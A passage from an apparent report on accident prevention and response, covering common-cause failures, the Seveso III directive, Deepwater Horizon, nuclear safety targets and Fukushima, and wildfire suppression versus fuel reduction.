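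Adding another barrier of the same type then helps very little. The table shows this for barriers that each fail 1 time in 100, on the assumption that a common cause disables all of them.

| Failures with a common cause | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
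| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 |

Making the first two sensors less alike would often do more good than spending the same money on a third. The two could measure in different ways, and different crews could maintain them. Physical separation matters too. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

Measurements from oil and gas installations suggest that engineers have been too optimistic about independence. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six installations and discussed the failures with the staff. They recommend β values of 11 to 20 per cent for various types of safety equipment, whereas an industry handbook from 2013 gave 5 to 7 per cent. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5 to 12 per cent. In the two-barrier example, that change would make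 a joint failure about twice as likely.

The rates varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. Hauge and colleagues studied failures among components of the same type, and components of different types, such as a valve and an alarm, should share fewer causes of failure. Even so, an analyst needs evidence to assume complete independence.

### What European law requires

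European Union law requires companies to prepare for accidents even when their own calculations suggest that accidents are very unlikely. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) makes operators responsible for preventing major accidents and for limiting the harm from any that occur. It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town near a plant that released toxic dioxin in 1976. The directive covers sites that hold more than specified quantities of dangerous substances and imposes stricter rules on "upper-tier" sites, which hold the most. A company can sometimes avoid these rules by storing less, which gives it a reason to follow Kletz's advice.

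The main requirements are:

- **Prevention policy:** every operator must write down its safety aims and responsibilities, put them into practice, and review the policy at least every five years.
- **Safety report:** upper-tier operators must show that they have identified possible major accidents and taken measures on both sides of the bow-tie.
- **Internal emergency plan:** upper-tier operators must plan what to do inside the site.
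- **External emergency plan:** public authorities must plan what to do outside an upper-tier site, using information from the operator. They must review and test the plan at least every three years.
- **Land-use planning:** the European Union requires governments to control where companies build new plants and what others build nearby. At Bhopal, makeshift homes stood right beside the site.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the latest figures. The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022. The database lists 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, or 15.5 a year. The Commission's own figure of 22 a year also includes near misses. The Commission's earlier *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017) lists 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, or about 28 a year.

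The real decline is probably smaller. Governments often publish reports long after an accident, which may explain why only 6 of the 62 accidents date from 2022. The United Kingdom, which had about 8 per cent of the sites in 2018, has also left the EU. The Commission considers the figures evidence that the directive helps keep accidents rare, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the decline the directive caused.

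The Commission's text reports 40 deaths over the four years, 39 of them on site, although a chart in the same document adds up to 24. External emergency plans therefore seldom save lives in an ordinary year and matter mainly in rare disasters like Bhopal. Authorities had drawn up a plan or granted an exemption for 96 per cent of upper-tier sites, but as of 2022 they had not tested 21 per cent of the existing plans in the previous three years. Most authorities blamed the Covid-19 pandemic.

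### Deepwater Horizon

The oil industry neglected a different part of the response before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The rig was drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, in about 1,500 metres of water. On 20 April 2010 the cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

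The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Its blades were supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, but the pipe had bent off centre and the blades could not cut it cleanly. The explosion probably also damaged the cables the crew used to control the device, so the accident disabled part of the response to it.

Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP first lowered a steel dome over the main leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. Pumping heavy mud into the well didn't work either. On 15 July engineers stopped the flow by closing the valves on a capping stack, a heavy assembly they had fitted on top of the failed preventer. The US government estimated that 4.9 million barrels had left the well, but a court later put the figure at 4 million. A presidential commission concluded that neither the industry nor the government had been ready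 for a blowout in deep water.

Within a week of the capping, four large oil companies announced a $1 billion plan for a shared containment system. The company they founded keeps capping stacks and collection equipment ready for use in the Gulf. US regulators now require deepwater operators to show they have access to such equipment before drilling. In a 2012 exercise, crews lowered a capping stack to the seabed in about 2,100 metres of water.

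Assuming a constant flow rate, capping the Macondo well after two weeks would have made the spill about five-sixths smaller. The capping equipment would have cost little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that BP paid. But a cap that arrives days later can't protect the people on the rig, so a well still needs to be sound and have a working blowout preventer.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

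Investigators found avoidable mistakes behind both disasters, which suggests that a careful enough organisation could prevent them. But according to Charles Perrow's theory, which Jackson applies to AI, no amount of care is enough in some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) Perrow, a sociologist, described the two properties that such systems share:

- **Complex interactions:** parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see.
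- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that people have no time to stop and work out what is wrong.

Perrow argued that extra safety devices may make accidents more likely because they add parts that can interact. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate surprises, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control so that everyone responds immediately and in the same way.

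In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, reached more optimistic conclusions by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, formal rank mattered in routine work, but when the pace increased, decisions passed to whoever knew the most about the problem. Even junior sailors could halt landings if they saw danger. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own errors without expecting punishment. These practices let crews switch between central and local control, which addressed Perrow's management problem.

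The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many others adopted the same practices and still had disasters. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's better. The absence of accidental nuclear war seemed to support the Berkeley researchers' theory, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

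Perrow's theory is hard to test, however, because supporters can attribute a long safe period to luck and critics can find a mistake behind almost any accident. The theory also explains fewer disasters than its name suggests. Perrow later wrote that Bhopal was not a normal accident in this sense. The disaster had familiar causes, such as neglected equipment and pressure to save money, and managers had plenty of warning from earlier leaks.

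Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that both sides confuse safety with reliability. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999. When its legs unfolded, the jolt produced a brief signal from the landing sensors, as engineers knew it might. The software most likely registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Multiplying failure rates would not account for such an accident, because no component had failed.

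Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using her method first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too early or too late. Finally, they work out how each of these situations could arise. Researchers have also applied the method to AI systems.

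At Bhopal, this kind of analysis would include the managers who switched off the refrigeration and the officials who let homes stand beside the plant, whereas a standard LOPA would start with water entering the tank. The method doesn't produce an accident rate, so a company can't use it alone to decide whether another barrier is worth the money. Most evaluations have compared how many hazards the method and older techniques find, which doesn't show whether plants that use it have fewer accidents.

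## Nuclear reactors and separate targets for prevention and containment

Nuclear regulators set one numerical target for preventing an accident and another for containing it. By contrast, a chemical company using layer of protection analysis can usually make up for a weak barrier with a stronger one elsewhere, as long as the overall accident rate is low enough.

The most important reactor accident is damage to the core, which holds the uranium fuel. Control rods can stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A day after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the fuel overheats and melts. Most reactors therefore stand inside a containment, a strong steel or concrete structure meant to hold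 in the radioactive material.

### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, divides defence in depth into five levels.

| Level | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, careful construction and operation |
| 2 | Correct faults before they become accidents | Control systems, inspections |
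| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency core cooling, backup generators |
| 4 | Control accidents worse than designers planned for | Portable pumps, venting to protect the containment |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Sheltering, evacuation, food restrictions |

Levels 1 to 3 prevent core damage, and level 5 is entirely response. Level 4 includes both prevention and response, because operators first try to save the core with whatever equipment still works and then, if the fuel melts, try to keep the containment intact.

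The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) updates the agency's method for finding gaps in these defences. For each level, analysts list what could threaten the reactor's safety functions, how each threat could arise, and what the plant has in place against it. The resulting checklist has no probabilities, so a company can't use it to work out how strong each level needs to be.

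### The American targets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses three measures that do have numbers:

- **Core damage frequency** is how often analysts expect core damage per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.
- **Large release frequency** is how often they expect a large amount of radioactive material to escape.
- **Conditional containment failure probability** is the chance that the containment fails once the core has been damaged.

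For new designs, the NRC's goals are core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a large release less than once in a million reactor-years, and containment failure in at most 1 in 10 core damage accidents. For existing reactors, it mainly uses large early release frequency, which counts only large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. The benchmark is one in 100,000 reactor-years.

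A new design that barely met the core damage and containment goals would average one containment failure per 100,000 reactor-years (1/10,000 × 1/10). If every such failure caused a large release, the design would miss the large release goal by a factor of ten. The designer would have to improve prevention, containment or both.

Without the containment goal, a designer could rely on prevention alone. *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), an exhibit filed with the NRC, estimates that Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once in 2 million reactor-years. At that rate, the AP1000 would meet the large release goal even with no containment.

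The NRC doesn't accept that trade because nobody can check such a low estimate against experience. Suppose analysts estimate that core damage occurs once in a million reactor-years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and the true rate is once in 10,000. The weighted average is about once in 92,000, eleven times the estimated rate. A containment that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce the rate of releases to about once in 900,000, provided that whatever the analysts overlooked doesn't also damage the containment.

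Good prevention and weak containment have occurred together. The NRC assessed the two separately in a study of five American plants. For Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it estimated that internal faults would damage the core only about once in 200,000 reactor-years, but that the containment would fail early in roughly half of those accidents. Peach Bottom has the same general type of containment as the reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

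However, a change that makes a reactor safer can also make it miss the 1-in-10 goal. For example, a design might have ten core damage accidents per million reactor-years, with the containment failing in 5 per cent of them, or 0.5 failures per million reactor-years. If an engineer eliminates eight of those accidents, all of which the containment would have survived, the rate of containment failures stays at 0.5, but only two accidents remain, so the failure probability per accident rises to 25 per cent. This is a good reason to treat the figure as a goal rather than a strict limit, as the NRC does.

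The NRC derived its benchmarks from broader health goals, adopted in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a nuclear accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents, and there is a similar goal for cancer. The benchmarks are much stricter than these goals, according to EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies. If a large early release happened once every 100,000 reactor-years, with the most serious consequences from one modelled plant, the risk of early death would be more than 30,000 times lower than the health goal allows. But the health goals count only deaths from radiation, not contaminated land or the harm done by moving people away from it.

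### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The NRC published its main reactor proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in July 2026, and in August it expected to publish the final rule that December. The proposal sets no new values for the goals, which are Commission policy and not part of the regulations under revision. A second reactor proposal followed in September, and the list of changes in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) doesn't include the goals either.

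The July proposal would give core damage frequency and large early release frequency a larger role. Plant owners could use them to show that a modification is too minor to need the NRC's approval, although they would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. Existing NRC guidance treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million reactor-years as very small. That threshold is reasonable for a reactor with an initial frequency of one in 100,000, but an increase of that size would roughly triple the estimate for an AP1000. In 2009, members of an NRC advisory committee were already discussing how well such numbers suit new reactors.

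Two other changes could affect the balance between prevention and containment without altering any target. One concerns "functional containment", in which several barriers together serve the purpose of a containment building. In some new designs, the most important barrier is a coating on each particle of fuel. Because the coating both prevents a release and contains the radioactive material, it is harder to set separate targets for prevention and containment. The existing containment rules would still apply to ordinary water-cooled reactors.

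The other change would sort possible accidents by how often their causes occur, and owners could drop some of the rarest from their safety analysis. This would save work on very unlikely accidents, but it would also make safety depend more on estimates of how often rare events happen. The owners of Fukushima Daiichi had badly underestimated the risk of a large tsunami.

### What the accident record can show

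The world's power reactors have operated for a little over 20,000 reactor-years and have had three severe accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, somewhat worse than the American goal of one in 10,000.

Three accidents are too few to show that reactors miss the goal. If the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 32 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents gives a higher rate. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the total to five, or one in 4,000 reactor-years. Including partial meltdowns at small and experimental reactors would raise the rate further. However, most of these reactors were old designs,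 and Chernobyl's would never have got a licence in the United States.

The record since Fukushima is also inconclusive. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years without another severe accident, but even at the old rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, there was a 40 per cent chance of having none in that time. The record could never confirm an estimate like the AP1000's, since a fleet of 400 reactors would need 5,000 years to accumulate 2 million reactor-years.

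There is even less evidence about containment. The containment structure at Three Mile Island held, those at Fukushima leaked, and Chernobyl had no comparable structure. One failure in two accidents looks far worse than a failure rate of 1 in 10, but it would happen about a fifth of the time if that rate were correct.

As with chemical plants, low accident rates at individual sites add up. If each of 400 reactors had core damage once in 10,000 years, there would be an accident somewhere every 25 years on average.

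### Fukushima

Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. They shut down automatically, so the remaining task was to remove the decay heat. The plant then lost its means of doing so in the following order:

1. **Power from the grid.** The earthquake damaged the lines and switching equipment. The emergency diesel generators started as designed.
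2. **Seawater pumps.** About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site and wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the ocean.
3. **Generators and switchboards.** Water knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. Two of the 12 were air-cooled and stayed dry, but the flood had ruined the switchboards they needed. The last generator, at Unit 6, kept Units 5 and 6 safe.
4. **Batteries.** Units 1 and 2 lost battery power, which left their operators without lights or working gauges. Some of Unit 3's batteries survived.
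5. **Cooling that didn't need the generators.** Unit 1's emergency cooling all but stopped when the power failed, and its fuel began to melt within hours. Steam-driven pumps kept Unit 3 cool for about 35 hours and Unit 2 for about 70.

The plant was designed with many barriers, but one flood disabled most of them. Chemical engineers use the beta factor to allow for such common-cause failures. The flood also hampered the response, and crews had to power instruments with car batteries and open vents by hand in high radiation. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the Unit 1 and Unit 3 buildings, wrecking hoses and cables that crews had just laid. More hydrogen travelled from Unit 3 through shared pipes and exploded in the Unit 4 building, although that unit's reactor had no fuel in it. The off-site emergency centre, 5 kilometres away, also lost power and had to move because of the radiation.

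The owner, TEPCO, had assumed a tsunami of no more than about 6 metres, and the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Water somewhat above the assumed height would have damaged the seawater pumps, but water above 10 metres could reach almost everything at once. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists it among the lessons of the accident, along with the need for independent levels of defence. The IAEA revised its design requirements accordingly.

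The accident was probably avoidable. In 2008 a TEPCO study calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of acting on it. The Onagawa plant, built nearly 15 metres above the sea, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely.

### Portable pumps and generators

After Fukushima, American plants adopted a strategy called FLEX to prepare for failures that designers haven't foreseen. According to the NRC, plants rely first on installed equipment protected from natural hazards, then on portable equipment kept on site, and finally on equipment brought from elsewhere. The aim is to cool the core and the used fuel and keep the containment intact for as long as necessary. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold pumps, generators and hoses with standard fittings, and can deliver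 them to any US plant within about 24 hours. France has a similar arrangement, with specialist crews at several regional bases.

Equipment that took 24 hours to arrive would have been much too late for Unit 1 at Fukushima, but it might have saved Units 2 and 3 if crews could have got it through the wreckage and connected it. Plants therefore also need their own portable pumps, stored where a flood or earthquake that damages the plant won't destroy them.

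The NRC was less willing to require stronger containment. It ordered reactors with containments like Fukushima's to install vents that would work during a severe accident, so that operators could relieve the pressure before the structure failed. NRC staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material on the way out. After further analysis, the commissioners dropped the filter proposal in 2015 because the estimated risk to the public was already so low, in effect letting a good score on prevention excuse a weaker response.

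### Deaths from the evacuation

More than 160,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident. Local authorities in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, which is more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. Most of those who died in the aftermath were elderly. The causes include exhausting journeys, interrupted medical care and years of stress in temporary housing. The total also includes people displaced by the tsunami, so the evacuation was not responsible for every death.

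The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker who developed lung cancer. A United Nations scientific committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation. Cancers caused by low doses would be impossible to pick out among ordinary cases, so researchers estimate their number with models. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University estimated about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They also estimated that the evacuation prevented at most 245 radiation deaths, so it may well have caused more deaths than it prevented.

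Officials didn't have these figures in March 2011. They could not know how much radioactive material would escape or that the wind would carry most of it out to sea. Evacuating healthy people who lived close to the plant was a sensible precaution. The worst mistakes were in evacuating people too frail to travel without care. At least 60 patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes had died by the end of March, some after hours on buses without medical staff.

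Shuhei Nomura and colleagues later studied five nursing homes that had evacuated. The death rate among residents was 2.7 times as high as before the accident, but it varied greatly between homes. The researchers linked the differences to the care residents received during and after the move. Some residents would probably have been safer staying indoors until suitable transport and beds were ready.

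The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let more plants match the size of their emergency planning zones to the risk from the reactor. In it, the NRC also recognises that protective actions should do "more benefit than harm", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. To apply that test in an emergency, officials would need to know beforehand which hospitals and nursing homes can shelter their patients, for how long, and where those patients could go.

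## Wildfire suppression and fuel reduction

Fire crews stop nearly all wildfires while they are small, but the few that escape cause most of the damage. In much of the western United States, decades of successful firefighting have left forests with more to burn, so the response to one fire can make later fires more hazardous.

### How initial attack works

Initial attack starts when a person, camera or satellite detects smoke and a dispatcher sends the nearest crews, engines and aircraft. The Forest Service's contracted initial attack crews have 18 to 20 firefighters each, according to NIFC. Crews usually start from a safe place, such as a road or bare rock, and work along the sides of the fire towards its front, clearing a strip of ground down to the soil, called a fireline, so that the flames run out of fuel. Aircraft can slow the fire with water or retardant, but people on the ground generally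 have to finish the line and put out whatever is still smouldering beside it.

A simplified example shows why speed matters. Suppose a fire spreads outwards in a circle at 10 metres a minute. Its edge grows by 2π × 10, or about 63 metres, every minute. If crews build 80 metres of fireline a minute, they gain only 17 metres on the fire each minute. Crews who arrive after 10 minutes face 628 metres of edge and need about 37 minutes to surround it. Crews who arrive after an hour face 3,770 metres and need over three and a half hours. If the fire spreads twice as fast, its edge grows by 126 metres a minute and they can never surround it.

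| Crews arrive after | Fireline built per minute | Time to surround the fire | Area burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80 metres | 37 minutes | 68 hectares |
| 10 minutes | 160 metres | 6 minutes | 9 hectares |
| 1 hour | 80 metres | 3 hours 40 minutes | 2,500 hectares |
| 1 hour | 160 metres | 39 minutes | 310 hectares |

Doubling the number of crews reduces the burned area by seven-eighths, because it raises their gain on the fire from 17 metres a minute to almost six times that. Dispatchers therefore have good reason to send more crews than a small fire seems to need.

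Real fires are rarely circular, since wind and slopes stretch them. The example also assumes that the whole edge keeps growing until crews surround the fire. In practice, each finished stretch of line stops the fire there, so crews would finish sooner. But embers can start new fires beyond the line, and a fire may speed up when the wind rises.

### The fires that escape

In the Pacific Northwest, the U.S. Forest Service kept 98.9 per cent of fires from becoming large in 2025. Its chief, Schultz (2026), told Congress that the agency's overall success rate that year was the highest in 12 years. The national figure has usually been about 97 or 98 per cent. Oregon's forestry department stopped about 94 per cent of its fires before they exceeded 10 acres (4 hectares), according to Western Livestock Journal's *Fewer acres burned in Oregon’s 2025 wildfire season* (2025). Oregon's rate isn't directly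 comparable with the Forest Service's, because a fire can grow well beyond 10 acres before the Forest Service calls it large.

Raising the share of fires that crews contain from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number that escape, but the benefit depends on which fires they stop.

In *The fastest-growing and most destructive fires in the US*, Balch, Iglesias and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to measure the daily growth of about 60,000 American fires from 2001 to 2020. They defined a fast fire as one that grew by more than 1,620 hectares in a day. Fast fires made up only 2.7 per cent of the total but accounted for 78 per cent of the buildings destroyed, 66 per cent of the deaths and 61 per cent of suppression costs. The researchers chose the threshold because it predicted heavy losses well, so some concentration of damage above it was inevitable. The satellite record also leaves out most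 of the small fires that crews put out quickly, so fast fires are closer to 0.1 per cent of all ignitions.

Fast wildfires are hard to stop because they ignite too many houses at once. Most houses catch fire from embers that the wind carries ahead of the flames. Crews can put out these small fires one at a time when a wildfire moves slowly, but in a fast one they have to concentrate on getting people out. The 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado travelled 3 miles within an hour of starting and eventually burned more than 1,000 homes.

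Fires in the western states are also growing faster. Balch and colleagues found that the average fire's peak daily growth rate was about 2.5 times as high in 2020 as in 2001.

### How suppression builds up fuel

In 1935 the Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m. policy", which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. The agency kept the policy until the 1970s.

Many dry western forests once burned every few years or decades. Lightning started some of these fires, and Native Americans lit others. The flames mostly stayed near the ground, killing young trees and burning up dead wood without harming the large trees. When crews began putting these fires out, the young trees survived and the dead wood piled up. Some forests that once had about 64 trees per acre now have more than 300, according to a document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). Flames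 can climb from small trees into the tops of large ones, where they are much harder to fight. Logging, grazing and a warmer climate have also changed these forests.

Suppression has a second effect that doesn't depend on fuel. Crews can put out mild fires more easily than intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly intense. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this suppression bias. It is hard to measure directly because almost no landscape is free of firefighting, so the researchers simulated thousands of forest fires under five policies, using the same weather, fuel and ignitions for each. One policy was no suppression, and three suppressed mild fires more heavily than intense ones, to varying degrees. The fifth, a "progressive" policy, concentrated on the more intense fires that crews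 could still control. The researchers also varied the dryness and the amount of fuel over ranges that represented 240 years of change.

| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire that burned severely | Baseline | More than twice the baseline | 15–17% below the baseline |
| Burned area doubles as the climate dries | Every 39 years | Every 14 years | Every 44 years |
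| Burned area doubles as fuel builds up | Every 94 years | Every 19 years | Every 133 years |

Maximum suppression increased average fire severity by about as much as a century of climate change or fuel build-up. With suppression, the largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without it.

In these simulations, suppression reduced the total area burned, and the faster growth began from a smaller base. Suppose 1,000 hectares would burn without suppression, 20 per cent of them severely. If suppression reduces the total to 300 hectares but raises the severe share to 45 per cent, the severely burned area falls from 200 hectares to 135. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a 2013 simulation of Catalonia in Spain, found that strong active suppression could reduce the burned area by up to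 89 per cent, even in a worsening climate. When crews relied mainly on opportunities created by earlier fires, the reduction was only about 10 per cent.

Kreider and colleagues recommend letting more fires burn where it is safe and conditions are mild, but forecasts can be wrong. In July 2025, managers at the Grand Canyon initially tried to confine the Dragon Bravo Fire instead of putting it out at once. The wind rose about a week later, and the fire destroyed the historic lodge on the North Rim. A manager who lets a fire burn takes an immediate and visible risk for a benefit that may come decades later.

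### Thinning and prescribed burning

Land managers can also remove fuel by cutting small trees to thin forests and by setting prescribed burns, which are planned fires in suitable weather.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of studies in western conifer forests, Kimberley Davis and colleagues found that prescribed burning, alone or after thinning, reduced the severity of later wildfires by 62 to 72 per cent compared with untreated forest. Thinning followed by burning the cut material in piles had a similar effect. Thinning alone reduced severity less, since it can leave branches and dead wood on the ground. The average benefit fell by more than half when the wildfire came over ten years after treatment.

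A fire's severity does not measure how much it harms people. Frederik Strabo and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, estimated the damage avoided when 285 fires in western states burned into areas the Forest Service had already treated to reduce fuel. They put the benefit at about $3.70 for every dollar spent, with around half of it coming from people breathing less smoke. This is an average across past projects, which varied greatly, and the value of a new project depends on its location.

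Fuel treatment does little in several situations:

- **No fire arrives.** In one national study, only about 7 per cent of treated areas met a wildfire during the 15-year study period. If a site has a 1 per cent chance of burning each year and a treatment works for ten years, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will never be useful.
- **The vegetation grows back quickly.** Grass can return within a season, and 16 of the 20 fastest fires that Balch and colleagues recorded burned mainly in grassland.
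- **The forest or shrubland naturally burns severely.** Some high, cold forests and the chaparral shrubland of southern California did not depend on frequent mild fires, so thinning doesn't restore an earlier, safer state.
- **Embers cross the treated strip.** In strong winds they can ignite houses several kilometres away.

Prescribed burns can also escape. The Forest Service says fewer than 1 in 500 do, but in 2022 two burns it set in New Mexico to reduce fuel started wildfires that merged and burned more than 340,000 acres.

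### Preventing ignitions and protecting houses

People caused 63 per cent of the Pacific Northwest's fires in 2025, according to the U.S. Forest Service. These fires can be especially dangerous because people and power lines start them in dry, windy weather when lightning is uncommon. Balch and colleagues note that people start nearly all the fires that threaten homes.

Education can be a cheap way to prevent wildfires. Jeffrey Prestemon and colleagues studied Florida's programme of broadcasts, brochures and talks from 2002 to 2007. They found that it reduced fires from burning rubbish, campfires, smoking and children, and that extra spending would prevent about 35 times its cost in damage. This ratio would fall as the programme grew, because it would already have reached the people who were easiest to persuade. Education also doesn't prevent fires caused by faulty power lines. To prevent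 those, some Californian utilities use sensitive settings that cut the power within a fraction of a second of a fault, but these cause more blackouts.

In January 2025, wind-driven fires in Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and killed at least 31 people. On the first night the wind was too strong for firefighting aircraft to fly safely. Once the flames reached dense neighbourhoods, burning houses ignited the ones beside them. The main fuel there was the houses themselves, so clearing more brush in the hills could not have removed it.

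Owners can make a house harder to ignite, for example with a fire-resistant roof, fine mesh over the vents, and no plants or wooden fences touching the walls. In a 2025 study of five earlier Californian fires, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a model that suggested hardening houses and clearing the ground around them could reduce losses by about half. After the Los Angeles fires, California's governor ordered officials to complete rules for the first 5 feet around houses in high-risk areas.

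In *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, the economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower compared how houses of different ages on the same streets fared in wildfires. Those built under California's 2008 wildfire code were about 40 per cent less likely to burn down than houses from 1990. The code also made close neighbours safer, a benefit owners have little reason to consider when deciding whether to replace a roof. But building codes mostly apply to new houses, so a town's older houses may remain vulnerable for decades unless somebody pays to improve them.

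### What governments spend

In recent years the Forest Service has devoted about half its budget to fire, up from 15 per cent three decades ago, according to Inside Climate News' *Hope—and Many Fears—Follow in the Wake of Trump's Plan*. Most of that money pays for fighting fires or preparing to fight them. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave the Forest Service and the Interior Department roughly $4 billion for suppression, including a reserve fund, and $400 million for fuel reduction in their regular budgets. This ten-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the 2021 infrastructure law provided several hundred million dollars more a year for fuel work.

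British Columbia spent about C$1.1 billion fighting fires in its record 2023 season, while its main prevention programmes received tens of millions a year. Such comparisons depend heavily on the year because suppression spending, unlike prevention grants, rises automatically in a bad season.

After fires killed more than 110 people in 2017, Portugal increased prevention's share of its wildfire budget from about 20 per cent that year to nearly half by 2021. The total budget more than doubled, so Portugal could spend more on prevention without cutting firefighting. Fires burned more than 500,000 hectares in 2017, less than 150,000 in each of the next seven years, and more than 250,000 in 2025. Better prevention probably helped reduce the burned area, although Portugal also improved its firefighting, and the weather varied.

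The United Nations Environment Programme's *Spreading like Wildfire* (2022) proposed a general formula of one-third of wildfire spending for response and two-thirds for planning, prevention, preparedness and recovery. Only about a third of the total would go to reducing risk, since the larger share also covers training crews beforehand and restoring land afterwards. In bow-tie terms, the proposal therefore favours prevention less than it first appears to. No fixed ratio can suit every country either, because under the cost-plus-loss model the best amounts depend on what the next dollar would achieve.

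### Firefighting as a subsidy

Free fire protection makes it cheaper to live in fire-prone places. In *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), Baylis and Boomhower used firefighting cost records from the western states to estimate how much governments spend to protect private homes. They compared fires that started at different distances from houses and found that agencies spent much more when homes were nearby.

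Firefighting costs rise steeply when a fire threatens a few homes, but adding more homes there raises them much less. A scattered settlement therefore costs far more per house to defend than a dense one. In the riskiest places, the expected cost of future protection exceeded 20 per cent of a home's value. Taxpayers elsewhere pay most of that cost, so buyers and local planners have less reason to avoid such places or to make the houses there safer.

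Charging owners for the risk would reduce the subsidy, but only if the charge varied with the danger. From 2011 to 2017, California collected a fee of about $150 a year from homes in areas where the state fights fires. Owners of safe and dangerous houses paid the same amount, so the fee raised money without giving anyone a reason to build elsewhere or clear brush. Insurance premiums can reflect risk more closely, but they cover the loss of a house, not the public cost of defending it.

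### American policy in 2026

In 2026 the US government returned to a policy of putting out every new fire. The Forest Service plans to use "full suppression" on every unplanned ignition (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, *Tom Schultz outlines 2026 Forest Service fire strategy*, 2026). The new US Wildland Fire Service, which combines crews from across the Interior Department, does the same. AP's *Full suppression* (2026) calls this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire to manage land. There is still some discretion, as the head of the new service says that firefighters, not land agencies, will decide when a fire may burn (Richards, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, 2026).

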